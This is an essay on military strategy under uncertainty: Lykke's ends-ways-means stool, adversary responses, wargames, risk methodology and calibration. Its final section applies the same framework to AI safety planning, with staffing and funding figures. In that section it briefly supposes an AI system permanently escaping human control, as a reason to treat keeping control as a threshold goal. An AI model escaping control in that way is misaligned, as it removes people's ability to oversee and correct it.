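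The two approaches can recommend opposite things. Suppose an invader is preparing to attack the third region, where the garrison has a river at its back. A planner who focuses on balance asks how many more units the garrison needs. One who has read Schelling asks what would make the invader decide not to attack, and might blow up the bridges behind the garrison. This adds no units and leaves the soldiers worse off if the attack comes, and the stool model would count it only as a loss of means. But the invader can now see that the soldiers cannot retreat and will probably fight to the end.

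Da Costa worries that balance has become a mental shortcut for American officers, drawing their attention to the efficiency of their own resources and away from the opponent. If resources are plentiful, they may not bother to be clever. He also points out that when strategy means any matching of ends, ways and means, it is hard to say how a strategist's training should differ from a doctor's. These worries are reasonable, but da Costa poses many of them as questions, and his chapter doesn't test whether officers taught with the stool pay less attention to their enemies. He thinks the two approaches could be combined.

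Milevski objects that Schelling's approach, too, is incomplete, because it covers decisions but not how well anyone carries them out. Once a poker player decides to fold, folding takes no skill. An army can make the right decision and then fight badly, so blowing up the bridges impresses an invader only if the garrison can fight.

### The hearing of January 1987

Lykke heard a version of the objection before his essay reached *Military Review*. On 13 January 1987 he presented his model to the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose new chairman, Sam Nunn, wanted to examine the strategy behind the Reagan administration's defence spending. On the panel with him was Colonel Dennis Drew, who directed a research institute at the Air Force's Air University.

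Drew told the senators that Lykke's recipe for the strategy "stew" left out the nature of the conflict, which affects ends, ways and means. In a revolutionary war, he said, the government has to coordinate its political, economic and military efforts down to the battlefield, and its troops may need different training and equipment. In a nuclear war, planners would have almost no experience to base their decisions on.

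Webb reads Drew as saying that the model ignored the enemy, especially one fighting a total war while the United States fought a limited one. The words Webb quotes are about the kind of war rather than the enemy, but the kind of war depends heavily on what the enemy wants and how much it will sacrifice to get it. North Vietnam had far smaller means than the United States but was willing to commit a much larger share of them.

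Later in the hearing, the senators asked about the Soviet Union's grand strategy and how it hoped to prevail. Lykke didn't answer. Webb explains that Lykke had promised Army leaders he would keep to his slides and was uncomfortable in quick public exchanges, so his silence doesn't prove that the model is no help with such a question.

### A contest instead of a fixed requirement

A simple formula shows what a fixed requirement misses. Suppose two countries both want an island. The chance that the first one wins it is:

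p = m / (m + a)

The first country's means are m and its opponent's are a. If the first country has 60 units and its opponent has 40, p is 60/100, or 0.6. Economists call this formula a contest success function, and Gordon Tullock used a general version of it in 1980 to study how people compete for political favours.

Suppose the first country's planners decided at the start that they needed 60 units. If the opponent then rises from 40 units to 60, p falls to 0.5. The country can restore p to 0.6 by adding 30 units, but if the opponent also adds 30, p falls back to 0.5.

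The planners could instead set a target of 0.6 and work out what it takes. If m/(m + a) = 0.6, then m = 1.5a, so they need one and a half times whatever the opponent has. The last two columns of the table compare the shortfalls under the two methods:

| Situation | Own units | Opponent's units | Chance of winning | Shortfall if the requirement is always 60 | Shortfall if the target is p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
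| Start | 60 | 40 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent adds 20 | 60 | 60 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Country adds 30 | 90 | 60 | 0.6 | −30 | 0 |
| Opponent adds 30 | 90 | 90 | 0.5 | −30 | 45 |

If the requirement is fixed at 60 units, the shortfall is zero both before and after the opponent's first build-up, even though the build-up cuts the country's chance of winning by a sixth. By the last row, the country has 90 units, a surplus of 30 under the fixed method, but its odds of winning are worse than when it started with 60.

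The formula assumes that every unit counts the same, whoever commands it and wherever it fights. It can include a better way as a multiplier. If fortifications make each of 60 units worth 1.5, the country fights as though it had 90. The formula also assumes that only the ratio matters, so 6 units against 4 have the same chance as 600 against 400.

The formula also gives the weaker side generous odds. The general version raises both m and a to a power, and a higher power makes a lead worth more. A side with 60 units against 40 wins 69% of the time with a power of 2, and 88% with a power of 5. Nobody knows the right power for a given war in advance, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

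Finally, the formula assumes a single fight that one side wins without losing any of its means. King Pyrrhus of Epirus, one of Milevski's examples, beat the Romans at Heraclea in 280 BC and again the following year, and reportedly said that another such victory would ruin him. Each victory reduced the means he had for the next battle. The formula also excludes Schelling's kind of bargaining, in which the two countries might divide the island or trade it for something else.

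### How opponents answer each remedy

Adding means can prompt the opponent to add some too. Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 planned a battle fleet large enough to make Britain wary of fighting it. Britain responded by building more ships. In 1909 the British government planned to order four dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, but ordered eight after a public outcry. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then head of the Admiralty, announced that Britain would keep a 60% lead in dreadnoughts over Germany's existing programme and build two more for every ship Germany added to it.

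Under that policy, building more ships would have made Germany's position worse. Suppose Britain had 16 battleships and Germany had 10, which gives Germany a 38% chance of winning by the contest formula. If Germany built 5 more and Britain replied with 10, Britain would have 26 to Germany's 15, and Germany's chance would fall to about 37%.

Opponents do not always answer a build-up with one of their own. Britain could afford to answer Germany's naval build-up because it relied on its navy and kept a small army, while Germany also had to pay for a large army. Before adding means, a planner should ask what it would cost the opponent to offset them. The same question applies to any rivals, including companies racing to develop AI.

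New ways provoke a different kind of response. Milevski argued in Military Strategy Magazine that any way of fighting an intelligent enemy must thwart the enemy's plans before it can achieve one's own. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its German border, partly because it had far fewer men of military age than Germany and wanted to hold the border with fewer troops. In May 1940 Germany sent seven of its ten armoured divisions through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills beyond the main forts. France signed an armistice six weeks later.

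Supporters of the Maginot Line say that it worked because it discouraged a direct attack, and that the French army's mistake was to put weak divisions opposite the Ardennes. That is probably right, and it shows why a new way needs a second estimate, of the means required once the opponent responds. The French had worked out what it would take to hold the forts, but the forts made an attack elsewhere more likely. In the three-region example, an invader who finds 20 fortified units in every mountain pass may consider attacking from the coast instead. The estimated saving of 10 units per region is then too high unless it also accounts for the units needed to defend the beaches.

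When a government lowers its ends, the rival may be satisfied. An 1850 treaty barred either Britain or the United States from controlling a Central American canal alone. Britain gave up that protection in 1901, and within a few years it had withdrawn its last garrisons from Canada and brought warships home from American waters. The United States still pushed hard in its next dispute with Britain, over the Alaskan border in 1903, and got most of what it wanted. But the two countries didn't fight, Britain had more ships to counter Germany, and in 1917 the United States entered the First World War on Britain's side. Relations had been improving anyway, so the concessions may only partly explain these results.

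A rival may also take a lowered end as encouragement. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France stopped defending Czechoslovakia's borders and agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, which Hitler had called his last territorial demand in Europe. Six months later Germany occupied Prague, and it was soon pressing Poland to give up Danzig. The agreement also shifted means to Germany. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications at once, and in March the German army took over its tanks and arms factories.

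Governments can't always tell a limited demand, such as the United States' demand for a canal, from the first of a series, such as Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland. They can more easily check beforehand how a concession would change the balance of means. The canal would help the United States move its fleet between the oceans, but Britain wasn't planning to fight that fleet. Ceding the Sudetenland meant giving up Czech fortifications that stood in the way of an army Britain and France had good reason to fear.

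An opponent also makes it more dangerous to accept a risk. Suppose the government garrisons two regions and leaves the third empty. A storm that is equally likely to strike any of the three has a one-in-three chance of striking the empty one. An invader who knows where the troops are will probably choose the empty region every time.

### Putting the opponent into the requirement

A defender of the model can reply that the means required always depended on the opponent, and that planners who treated the requirement as fixed made a poor estimate because they left out the opponent's response. Yarger, who taught ends, ways and means for years, treated the adversary as the main difference between strategy and ordinary planning.

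One method is net assessment, which compares the two sides' forces, habits and likely moves together instead of studying each side alone. The Pentagon set up an office for it in 1973. In the island example, a net assessment would estimate how many units the opponent adds for each one the country adds. Suppose both have 60 units and the country wants to get back to a 0.6 chance of winning:

| Opponent's reply to each unit added | Units the country must add | Final forces |
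|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90 against 60 |
| One-third of a unit | 60 | 120 against 80 |
| Half a unit | 120 | 180 against 120 |
| Two-thirds of a unit or more | No number is enough | — |

Estimating the opponent's reply is better than assuming a fixed requirement. Planners can then see that they need 60 units rather than 30 if the reply is weak, and that they should try a different remedy if it is strong. But a small error in the estimate can double the requirement, and the opponent has good reason to hide how it will reply.

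Another way to estimate the requirement is to run a war game in which people play the opponent. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which the think tank CSIS ran 24 times. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains the mechanics. Teams of experts played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three to four weeks of fighting. The designers based the rules for deciding battles partly on past military operations. Between runs, they varied conditions such as which allies took part and which weapons each side had.

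In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. The designers ran their base scenario, the one they thought most likely, three times. China lost decisively in two runs, and in the third it captured a port but could not have defended its position by day 21. But Cancian and Heginbotham report in *The First Battle of the Next War* that the United States and its allies lost tens of thousands of service members, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and that these losses weakened the American position in the world for many years.

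The game addresses much of the objection to the stool because the Chinese teams could respond to what the American teams did, so the estimate of what it takes to defend Taiwan included at least some resistance. The designers could also see which assumptions mattered. They found that a force could be large enough to win and still suffer losses that might make its government wish it had found another way.

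But the share of victories among the 24 results depends on which scenarios the designers chose, so it is not a probability of winning. The experts playing China also had to guess what its leaders would do. The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan* notes that the American armed forces' own games tend to end in bitter defeat. A planner who based the requirement on those games would set it much higher.

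The game also started with each side's forces already in place, so it couldn't show how China would respond in the years before a war. CSIS published the results, so Chinese planners can read them. If the United States buys the weapons that did well in the game, China might build better defences against them, or blockade the island instead of invading.

*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 more games, in which CSIS later tested a blockade. In 21 games the designers fixed how far each side would escalate, and in the other five the teams chose for themselves. Overt Defense's *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?* (2025) reports that the teams were mostly reluctant to escalate but did so anyway. At the higher levels of escalation, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and China often lost more. An estimate for any single level has the same weakness as a fixed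 requirement of 60 units, because neither side can be sure that the fight will stay at that level.

A larger force can also provoke a worse response. In CSIS games about nuclear weapons, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was failing and defeat might have threatened the Communist Party's rule. American diplomacy that let China save face did much more to prevent nuclear use than nuclear threats did. Three of the games ended in nuclear holocaust. These were simulations, and nobody knows how real leaders would behave. But a planner who keeps adding means until victory is nearly certain should at least consider how the opponent will respond to losing.

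## Uncertainty that no remedy removes

Even if the invader never responds, the government's plan can fall short because nobody knows exactly what it requires. The generals estimated that 20 units behind fortifications could hold each region, so the army's 60 units would cover all three with none to spare. Suppose 60 is their best guess, but they think the true number is equally likely to be higher or lower and are about two-thirds sure that it lies between 50 and 70. A statistician would describe this as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10.

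The army has enough if its units at least equal the number the job turns out to need. With m units, the chance of that is:

chance of having enough = Φ((m − 60) / 10)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. Φ(0) is one-half, so a perfectly balanced plan with 60 units fails half the time.

| Units | Slack | Chance of having enough | Gain from the last 5 units |
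|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 50.0% | — |
| 65 | 5 | 69.1% | 19.1 points |
| 70 | 10 | 84.1% | 15.0 points |
| 75 | 15 | 93.3% | 9.2 points |
| 80 | 20 | 97.7% | 4.4 points |
| 85 | 25 | 99.4% | 1.7 points |

Slack is the means kept beyond the expected requirement, and each added unit reduces the chance of failure by less than the one before. The first 15 spare units cut that chance from 50% to about 7%, and the next ten cut it by only about 6 percentage points more.

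How much slack the government should build in depends on how bad failure would be. If losing would be as bad as wasting 100 units, another unit is worth adding as long as it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point, which it does up to the 77th unit. If losing would be as bad as wasting 1,000 units, the government should stop at the 87th. Ten times the stakes justify only ten more units because a bell curve assigns almost no probability to extreme requirements. On these figures, the chance that the job takes more than 120 units is about one in a billion, which is not a credible estimate for a war.

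Giving up a region, fortifying the passes and raising 30 units each brought the shortfall to zero. But if the estimate behind each plan is as likely to be low as high, each plan still has an even chance of coming up short.

A change of ways can also alter how uncertain the requirement is. Suppose the army has used an older kind of fortification for decades and knows that it takes about 66 units, with a standard deviation of 3. The new kind takes 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. With 62 units, the new kind has a 58% chance of success, compared with 9% for the old kind. With 70 units, the old kind has the better chance, 91% compared with 84%. A planner who compares only the averages would choose the new kind both times.

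### Probability and consequence

The slack calculation gives the chance of failure but not how much harm failure would do. American military planners' standard method, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology* (2023, revised again in July 2026), covers both. It defines risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do to something of value. By that definition, a strategy can carry plenty of risk even when its ends, ways and means are balanced, because harm can come from enemies, accidents and bad luck as well as from a shortfall.

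The 2023 method has four steps. In the first step, the assessor asks what is at risk, which for the three-region government might be control of the third region over the next three years. The assessor also works out the terms and standards with the risk's owner, the person ultimately responsible for managing it. In the second step, the assessor identifies what could cause the harm and estimates its probability, on a four-grade scale from very unlikely to very likely, and its consequence, on a four-grade scale from minor to extreme.

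The third step combines the two grades into a risk level of low, moderate, significant or high, and the owner decides whether that level is acceptable. For example, a likely event with major consequences is a significant risk. The assessor can add "trending up" or "trending down" to show where the risk is heading if nobody acts.

Finally, the owner chooses a response. There are four, and they only partly match the remedies for a tilted stool:

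| Response | What the owner does | In the three-region example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Goes ahead without trying to reduce the risk | Garrison the third region with too few units |
| Avoid | Gives up the activity, or moves the valued thing out of danger | Give up the third region |
| Mitigate | Makes the harm less likely or less severe | Fortify the passes or raise more units |
| Transfer | Changes when or where the risk falls, or who bears it | Ask a neighbour to defend the third region |

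Transferring risk does not correspond to any of the three legs of Lykke's stool (ends, ways and means), although governments routinely do it. The Joint Chiefs also recognise "residual risk", the risk that remains after the response, and hold that no one can reduce risk to zero while a threat exists. Their view is closer to Yarger's than to Lykke's.

The method has changed gradually. In the 2021 edition, the third response was "reduce" rather than "mitigate". The 2023 edition has standard time horizons (up to three years, two to seven, and five to 15), more guidance on the trend labels, and more on treating risk as an opportunity, such as by accepting a small danger in one place to gain an advantage in another.

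A shared scale is useful because commanders compete for the same forces. According to the National Defense University's publisher (NDU Press, 2023), the armed forces use the method to set priorities between regions and over time. Each year the chairman of the Joint Chiefs also sends Congress a risk assessment, and if the chairman rates a risk as significant or high, the law requires the Secretary of Defense to submit a plan for mitigating it. A moderate rating requires no plan, which may tempt officials to call a borderline risk moderate.

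The scale is coarse, though. In *Risk Hindered Decision Making*, published in The Strategy Bridge, Air Force officer Neils Abderhalden complained about the 2021 edition's probability bands, which ran roughly from 0 to 20%, 21 to 50%, 51 to 80% and 81 to 100%. In the army's plan, the chance of falling short is 46% with 61 units and 21% with 68, but the assessor would call both "unlikely". With 59 units, the chance rises to 54% and the assessor would call it "likely".

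Abderhalden's other main argument is less convincing. He claims that nobody can create or destroy risk, only accept it or move it, so a country that buys a weapon to counter a threat has turned a military risk into an economic cost. But a known cost isn't a risk. When the couple pay $150 to bury the bottom of their wire fence, they have less money, but the dog is less likely to get out and nobody else takes on that risk.

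His argument about time is stronger. Commanders usually serve for two or three years, so they have little reason to act on a danger that takes ten years to build up.

Multiplying probability by consequence also hides important differences. A very likely event with minor consequences and a very unlikely one with extreme consequences both come out as moderate, so likely truck thefts can get the same rating as a small chance of losing the capital. The Joint Chiefs therefore tell assessors to report the probability and the consequence along with the risk level.

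### Insufficiency and risk

Because Lykke's definition and the Joint Chiefs' are both in use, two officers can agree that a plan is "high risk" and mean different things. One may mean that it lacks troops and the other that it could start a wider war. Mazarr (2015), in *Rethinking Risk in Defense*, counted about half a dozen meanings in American national security and concluded that the word therefore had no meaning at the highest level of policy.

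Michael Mazarr, a political scientist, proposed that analysts examine a gap between ends and means under the heading of "sufficiency" and examine threats in their survey of the outside world. They would keep "risk" for what could go wrong as a result of carrying out a particular strategy. On this view, Lykke's tilting stool shows insufficiency rather than risk.

The proposal came out of a study of the financial crisis. Banks had elaborate risk models, and their risk officers could tell the board that there was, say, a 5% chance of losing more than a quarter of the invested capital in a year. But the critical assumptions behind the figures for subprime mortgages seldom reached the decision-makers. Mazarr saw the same danger in defence, where a coloured box marked "moderate risk" can let leaders stop thinking about a risk they should be debating.

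He also thought that the worst disasters happened when leaders refused to consider what their favoured plan might cause. His examples include the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and the chaos in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. He wanted every major decision to come with an assessment of how other actors would react, what second-order effects might follow and what failure would mean.

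A planner who looks only for a shortfall in means can miss risks that the strategy itself creates. Suppose the three-region government has 200 units, which is ample for its plan to garrison all three regions heavily. If the neighbouring country mistakes the build-up for preparations to invade and attacks first, the strategy will have caused the war it was supposed to prevent.

Mazarr called the comparison of means with ends "straightforward", but the slack calculation suggests that it often isn't. An army with 60 units and an estimated requirement of 60 looks sufficient but has an even chance of falling short. Reclassifying the gap among ends, ways and means doesn't make the requirement more certain, so a sufficiency analysis needs probabilities too.

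### Known and unknown odds

Those probabilities depend on the generals' standard deviation of 10, which is not based on measurement. The generals have never watched a hundred invasions of fortified passes and recorded how many units each one took.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can calculate the odds or learn them from experience, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. One of his examples of risk was champagne production. Producers don't know which bottles will burst while the wine matures, but the proportion that burst is nearly constant, so they can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost. A producer launching an unfamiliar product faces uncertainty, because there are no earlier cases similar enough to estimate the odds from.

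Military planning involves both measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. An army that has driven the same trucks for 20 years knows from its records how many will break down on a long march, and can plan spare capacity accordingly. It has no comparable records for predicting whether an ally will join the next war. Mazarr similarly described a range from forecasting the cost of military personnel, where data help a great deal, to deciding whether to invade Syria, where he thought risk assessments called for extreme caution.

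Many statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, so even a single event can have one. A government that pays for 75 units when it could have stopped at 60 has acted on some view of the odds, even if nobody wrote it down, and writing it down at least lets a colleague object. This seems right, but an estimate of 93% based on the judgment of three generals doesn't deserve the same trust as one based on 20 years of truck records, and the figure alone doesn't show where it came from.

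The political scientist Richard Betts took the doubts much further in "Is Strategy an Illusion?", a 2000 article in *International Security*. He set out and answered ten arguments that strategy can't do what strategists want from it. Two of the arguments concern prediction.

One argument is that nobody can tell a reasonable gamble from a foolish one until the result is in. Betts discussed Winston Churchill's decision to fight on after France fell in 1940, which now looks like one of the great strategic choices of the twentieth century. But some of the reasons behind it were wrong. For example, British leaders exaggerated the weakness of Germany's economy and hoped the United States would enter the war much sooner than it did. If Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union, historians might describe the choice as stubbornness that ruined Britain.

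The slack calculation illustrates the same difficulty. If a hundred governments each adopt a balanced plan with an even chance of success, about fifty will succeed. Generals from those fifty will write the textbooks, even though the plans that failed had the same odds.

On prediction, Betts also argues that war is too complicated for plans to control. Small accidents have large effects, and the results of a strategy may have little to do with its design.

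Betts answered that such chaos is common but doesn't govern everything. If it did, no plan would be better than any other, and a government would have no justification for killing people to carry one out. Strategists can't know the result in advance, but they can compare the stakes and roughly judge the odds, as Churchill had to. Betts concluded that sensible strategy is possible, though difficult and risky. He preferred simple plans because each extra step can fail. Five steps that each have a 90% chance of working have only a 59% chance of all working.

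This reply defends strategy but offers strategists little reassurance, because it depends on their ability to judge odds at least roughly, which researchers can test.

### How sure national security officials are

It is hard to tell whether a single probability estimate was right. A general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and loses may have misjudged the odds or been unlucky. With thousands of estimates, a researcher can check whether events people call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, is the largest published test of this kind on national security officials.

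Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners who were studying at one of four advanced military colleges in the United States, Canada and Europe. Each judged the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made 63,130 judgements.

| What officials said | How often the statement was true |
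|---|---|
| 90% chance | 57% |
| 10% chance | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman used the Brier score to rate each person. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If only 57% of such statements are true, that person averages 0.354, but would have averaged 0.245 by saying 57% every time. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.250.

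The people Friedman studied had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often. But their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

They also tended to lean toward whichever claim they were asked about. For 280 questions, Friedman asked some officials about a claim and others about its opposite, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average answers should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. A government could check for this bias by asking one group of generals for the chance that 20 units will hold the pass, and another for the chance that an attacker will break through. If the answers are 80% and 40%, they add up to more than 100%, so at least one group's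 estimate is too high.

Friedman gave a random subset of officials a short warning about how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took them two minutes to read on average. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't see it (lower is better). That is a real improvement for two minutes of reading, but answering 50% every time would still have scored better than the average warned official.

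These were quick answers to a survey, whereas staff officers may spend months on a real plan. Most of the questions were also about present facts, though the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts. An earlier study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. Friedman argues that first impressions still shape later analysis and that leaders often decide in a hurry. The survey is therefore strong evidence about officials' instincts but weaker evidence about their finished plans.

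For slack, the important error is underestimating the spread. Suppose the generals' best guess of 60 is right, but the standard deviation is 20 instead of 10. With 75 units, they believe their chance of success is 93%, but it is 77%. They would need 90 units for a 93% chance.

### Reserves, reversible steps and warning signs

A planner who can't know the requirement can still reduce the damage from a wrong guess. The oldest method is to hold some units back and send them where they turn out to be needed.

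A shared reserve needs less slack than three separate ones. Suppose each region needs 20 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.8, and the errors are independent. (The standard deviation for the three together is then 10, as before.) If the army stations 29 units permanently in each region, it uses 87 units and has an 83% chance of meeting the need in all three. If it keeps small garrisons and sends the rest wherever the need is greatest, it has a 93% chance with only 75 units. The shared reserve does better with 12 fewer units because when one region needs more than average, another usually needs less.

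This depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be. If the generals are wrong about how well fortifications work, they are probably wrong about every pass. In the extreme case where all three regions always need the same number, the chance with 75 units drops to about 81%. The reserve also has to arrive in time, which an invader will try to prevent.

The government can also take steps that it can undo. It could fortify one pass first, hold an exercise there, and go on to the other two only if the garrison of 20 holds. If fortifying a pass costs the same as 4 units, a failed experiment wastes the money for 4 units instead of 12, but the other two passes stay weak for longer.

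The remedies differ a good deal in how easily a government can reverse them. It can cancel a delay or send borrowed warships back. Disbanding a unit is harder to undo, since an experienced sergeant takes ten years or more to replace, and a region given up may take a war to recover. When the estimates are poor, this is a reason to delay an end rather than drop it, even if both produce the same shortfall today. But commitments that are easy to reverse may not impress an enemy, which is why the reader in Schelling's example blows up the bridges.

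Reversible plans need warning signs that show when to reverse them. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method for the US Army called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions their plan rests on and pick out those that could plausibly fail and would ruin the plan if they did. For each one they choose a "signpost", an event that would show the assumption was failing. If the government assumes that no army can cross the mountains in winter, a signpost might be the neighbour buying snow vehicles. Planners then look for actions that would help keep the assumption true and others that would prepare them in case it fails.

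Raising 30 more units takes years, so six months' warning of an invasion helps only a government that already has a reserve. It must also be willing to act on a warning that may be false. In May 1973 Israel called up some reservists because an Egyptian attack looked possible, and no attack came. In October its leaders saw similar signs but didn't order full mobilisation until the morning of the day Egypt and Syria attacked. Betts, who also studied surprise attacks, found that governments had often received warnings and failed to respond in time. Responding to every warning is expensive, and each false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

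### Choosing a plan for many futures

Planners can also look for a plan that does tolerably in most of the futures they can imagine, rather than the one that does best in the future they expect. To do this, they don't need to agree on how likely each future is.

Suppose the government has 60 units and is considering three plans. It could fortify every pass and put 20 units in each region. It could give up the third region and put 30 in each of the others. Or it could fortify every pass, put 15 units in each region and hold 15 in reserve. A fortified region needs 20 units to resist an attack through the pass, or 25 if fortifications save only half as much as the generals hope. Any region needs 30 against an attack from the sea. The table shows how many regions the government would still hold:

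| Future | Fortify all three | Give up one | Fortify with a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on all three passes, fortifications work, roads open | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| The same attack, with snow blocking the roads | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack on all three passes, fortifications save only half as much, roads open | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Attack on one region from the sea, roads open | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Worst result** | **0** | **2** | **0** |

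Giving up a region is the worst choice in the first future, which is the one the generals expect. But it is the only plan that never leaves the government with fewer than two regions. Fortifying all three without a reserve also holds two regions on average over the four futures, but in at least one of them it holds fewer. Comparing the plans by their averages would hide this risk.

The choice still depends on what the government wants. If the three regions form a threshold end, because losing any one means losing the capital, giving one up fails in every row and the government has to gamble.

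Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, developed this kind of comparison into a method called robust decision making, described in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan against hundreds or thousands of futures, look for what the failures have in common, then try to fix the plan and test it again. In the table, the reserve plan does worst when snow blocks the roads, so the government might gain more from snowploughs than from another battalion.

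RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California that couldn't predict how the climate would change. Its existing plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the region became drier, less rain soaked into the groundwater, and climate change reduced the water the agency imported. The agency could watch for those conditions without deciding how likely they were.

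Analysts still have to choose which futures to include. If they add one in which the invader has ten times as many troops, every plan loses everything, and comparing the plans' worst results no longer shows which is better. If they count the futures in which a plan succeeds, they are in effect treating all the futures as equally likely. So the method still depends on judgements about probability, but it puts them in a list that other people can read and argue with.

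Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, offers a more compact approach called info-gap decision theory. The planner starts with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before the plan failed to reach that minimum. For the army, with an estimated requirement of 60 and m units available, the largest error it can absorb is:

robustness = (m − 60) / 60

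With 75 units, the plan still works if the requirement turns out to be 25% higher than the estimate. With 60 units, the balanced plan has zero robustness, meaning it works only if the generals have not underestimated the requirement at all. The conclusion is the same as with the bell curve, but it doesn't depend on assuming one.

The method can also reverse a planner's preference between two ways. On the best estimate, the new fortifications look better than the old kind because they need 60 units rather than 66. But if errors about the new kind could be about three times as large, the old kind can tolerate more error once the army has 69 units or more. Ben-Haim would advise a government with that many units to choose the old kind.

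Moshe Sniedovich, an Australian mathematician, objects that info-gap analysis starts from the estimate and works outwards, although it is meant for planners whose estimate is poor. The objection is strong when the estimate could be wildly wrong. If the generals have overlooked half of the invader's army and the job really takes 120 units, a plan that can absorb a 25% error fails just as surely as one that can absorb none.

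## How far the ends of AI safety plans exceed their means

The generals in the three-region example were unsure whether they needed 50 units or 70. People who plan for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, are much less sure how many researchers they need. They may already have nearly enough, or the problem may be one that no number of researchers can solve in time.

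One end of AI safety plans is to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it called for breakthroughs "to steer and control AI systems much smarter than us". This work is usually called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Another end is to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to design a pathogen. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan aims to "prevent threat actors from accessing dangerous capabilities". Other plans mainly aim to gain time. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, proposes measures to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years.

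Keeping control of AI looks like a threshold end, meaning that partial success is worth little. If an AI system permanently escapes human control, it hardly matters that its developers controlled it perfectly for the previous three years. But work that can't guarantee control can still be valuable if it makes losing control less likely. Cutting that chance from 20% to 10% would be worth a great deal.

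Preventing misuse is partly a threshold end, so partial success may not be enough. Stopping nine small attacks out of ten saves lives, but one engineered pandemic could kill millions. Attackers can also choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards at eight developers out of nine may achieve little. Gaining time usually has no threshold. A planner who wanted 20 years would still benefit from two, unless the delay was meant for a project that needs more than two.

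### People and money

A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The person who made the count found 115 AI safety organisations and estimated the staff of each from its website. Some of the estimates were far off. A member of one university group said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and a member of another thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people should have been counted.

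The figures for companies depend even more on the definition. The 2025 list has 25 people at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 200 there six months later. *Safety's rounding error*, by Mentat, gives Olson's total for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Hiring can't plausibly explain an eightfold difference at one company in six months, so the two counts probably define safety work differently.

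The field is also training people quickly. Its fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of staff counted in 2025. Not all of them will stay, and most are junior and need supervision from senior researchers, who are scarce.

For money, the fullest recent list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform for charitable grants. Its figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026:

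| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The funder's own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | An estimate; in June it was finalising over $130 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it planned to give, across all its causes |
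| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Eight others | $67 million | $202 million | Grant records, announcements and estimates |

Some of this money is only hoped for. By 1 November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June. Some grants are also counted twice, because one funder gave money to another.

A commitment made in 2026 may also pay for work in later years. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood, and $68 million over three years for another group, Epoch AI. Not all of the total will therefore be spent in 2026. But the total also leaves out most of what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

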